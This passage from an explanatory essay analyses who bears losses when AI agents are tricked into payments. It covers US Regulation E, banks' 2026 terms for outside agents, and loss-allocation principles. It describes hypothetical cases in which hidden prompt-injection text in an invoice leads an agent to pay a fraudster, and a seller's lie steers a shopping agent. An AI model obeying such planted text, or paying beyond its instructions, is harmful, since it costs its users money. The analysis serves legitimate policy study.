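In the United States, Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. If a thief takes a debit card, the consumer's liability is normally limited to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the loss, and can rise to $500 if they take longer. If they don't report fraud within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, their liability for transfers made after those 60 days has no fixed limit.

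A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. But if a consumer gives someone a card or password, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The regulation's official commentary applies this exception even when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave them.

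The exception looks bad for anyone who gives an agent their banking password, but it was written for people and organisations. Suppose a prompt injection makes a consumer's agent send $900 to a fraudster. There are at least three ways to apply the rule:

1. The agent's provider is an organisation to which the consumer gave access. The exception applies, and the consumer bears the loss.
2. The agent is the consumer's tool, like a browser, so the consumer initiated the transfer. The consumer bears the loss in this case too.
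3. The fraudster initiated the transfer by manipulating the agent, and had no authority from the consumer. The transfer is unauthorised, and the bank bears most or all of the loss.

The third reading reflects who caused the payment. Its weak point is that the fraudster never held the password or contacted the bank, so a court would have to decide that writing the hidden text amounted to initiating the transfer. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that no regulator or court has yet tested whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer gave access to.

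An American business in the invoice-case owner's position would probably have less protection than a consumer, because Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts. For most business transfers, state commercial law lets the bank hold the customer to a payment if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The agent would have passed that procedure using the owner's credentials.

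Protection also depends on the payment method. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an agent's purchase. American credit-card law lets a cardholder challenge a charge for goods that did not arrive as agreed, whereas Regulation E, the rule for debit cards, mainly covers whether the transfer was correct and authorised. Neither helps much in the running-shoe example, since the $160 pair arrives as ordered. The shopper's claim would be against the seller, for lying about the cheaper pair.

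### The banks' new terms

Several large American banks tried to settle the matter by contract in October and November 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported on 19 October that the banks would let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own. *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had argued on 13 October that unrestricted access would expose both the bank and its customers to unacceptable risks.

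The banks then told customers what would happen if they let an agent in anyway. The table mostly follows Colliander's account.

| Bank | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 October | Its terms forbid third parties from logging in with a customer's details. A customer who lets an outside AI in accepts all losses, including from unintended actions |
| Bank of America | 27 October | It warned customers not to give agents their login details |
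| Citi | Mid-November | The customer bears the loss even if the AI tool leaks their login details or someone hacks it |
| PNC | Mid-November | It changed its terms in the same week as Citi |
| Citizens | November | It emailed customers a similar message |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | It treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own |

Wells Fargo told customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself is stricter, according to Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), and makes customers responsible even when an agent acts on manipulated inputs, which would include a prompt injection.

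Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. Under the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer authorises every transaction by a person they have appointed to use the account, "including those you did not want or intend". But each appointed person needs their own username and password, and the bank offers tools to limit what that person can do. An agent that logs in as the customer has no separate identity for the bank to restrict.

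The customer must also withdraw the agent's authority in time, keep evidence of having done so and show it to the bank on request. According to Colliander, the bank says customers can grant and revoke access outside its systems, where it cannot always see the change. That is a fair reason to require notice but a weaker one to require proof, because under Regulation E a consumer can end someone's authority by telling the bank. A consultant quoted by Colliander also asked what happens if the customer can prove they told the agent to stop but it carries on.

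These terms cannot override the statute behind Regulation E, which voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. In court, the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan acknowledge that their terms apply only as far as the law allows. If courts accept the third reading of Regulation E, the terms will not prevent a consumer from getting a refund. They have more effect on business accounts, and on consumers who read them and decide not to complain.

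The banks also have commercial reasons to discourage outside agents. Colliander notes that agents could move customers' savings to whichever bank pays the most interest, which would make deposits more expensive for banks. Citi's new terms do not apply to its own agents. Regulators therefore have reason to check whether the terms go further than security requires, though the security concern may still be valid.

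PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining banks' liability terms for AI agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was looking into whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. Neither report describes a finding against a bank. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

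### Who could have prevented the loss

One common principle is to place a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that gives them a reason to prevent such losses. Another is to place it on whoever can best absorb it. When an agent is deceived into paying, the two principles often assign the loss to different parties.

**The customer** chooses the agent, sets its limits and is the only one who knows what they wanted. A customer who always got a refund might give an agent unlimited authority. In the invoice case, a payee list would have stopped the fraud, so it is somewhat fair for a customer who refused to set one to bear part of the loss. But customers cannot see hidden text and have almost no way to judge how easily an agent can be deceived. Making them liable cannot lead them to choose safer models if nobody publishes which ones are safer.

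The customer's bank is the last party that can stop the transfer. It can hold a first payment to a new account, compare the payee's name with the name on the account, or phone the business owner. The receiving bank can look for accounts that take in money and immediately pass it on, and the UK's equal split of reimbursement costs between the two banks gives it a reason to do so. Both banks can absorb a £900 loss far more easily than a small business can.

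Neither bank knows what the owner asked for or what the agent read. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that many banks cannot tell whether the customer is directing an agent's activity. If banks had to cover every mistake agents made, they would probably block agents altogether, as some already do. Freshfields warns that the banks' total exposure could be significant, given how fast agents can make payments.

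**The merchant** can easily prevent some frauds, because it controls its own listings and carts. A seller who lies about stock should clearly lose the sale. Holding merchants liable more broadly would be unfair to honest shops, which could face refund claims from customers who had changed their minds and blamed the agent. It would also not help with the false invoice, because the real supplier took no part in that payment and the fraudster is not available to pay.

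**The agent provider** can protect all its customers at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same agent, and there is a 10% chance each year of an attack that costs each of them £900. The provider could build a payee check for £500,000. The expected loss is:

10,000 × £900 × 10% = £900,000 a year

A provider that bore this loss would build the check. If customers bore it, each would expect to lose only £90 a year, and none could build the check alone. This is a good argument that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, a view PYMNTS attributes to a New York enforcement attorney.

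The attorney's test works well when the instructions are clear. An agent told to pay only listed accounts has exceeded its instructions if it pays any other account. But if a lie leads an agent told to buy running shoes for under $200 to choose the $160 pair, the agent has still followed its instructions. A provider may also be unable to pay. One successful attack on all 10,000 businesses would cost £9 million, more than many small software companies have, and an owner who runs a free open-source agent may have no provider to claim from.

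No single party can prevent every loss, so a better rule for consumers and small businesses would have the bank refund the customer promptly and then recover the money from whoever failed to apply a control they were responsible for. The agent's provider would pay if the agent ignored a payee list the owner had set, and the bank would pay if it had received the list and failed to check it. An owner who had knowingly let the agent pay anyone might have to bear a share of the loss.

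The UK's reimbursement scheme already works this way between banks, but a bank usually has no contract with the developer of a customer's outside agent, and so no easy way to recover its money. Freshfields suggests that banks agree to share risks with agent developers, which would work for agents that connect with the bank's permission. For other agents, legislators would have to create a right to claim. The EU's provisional agreement creates a similar right by letting a bank that has refunded a fraud victim claim from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it.
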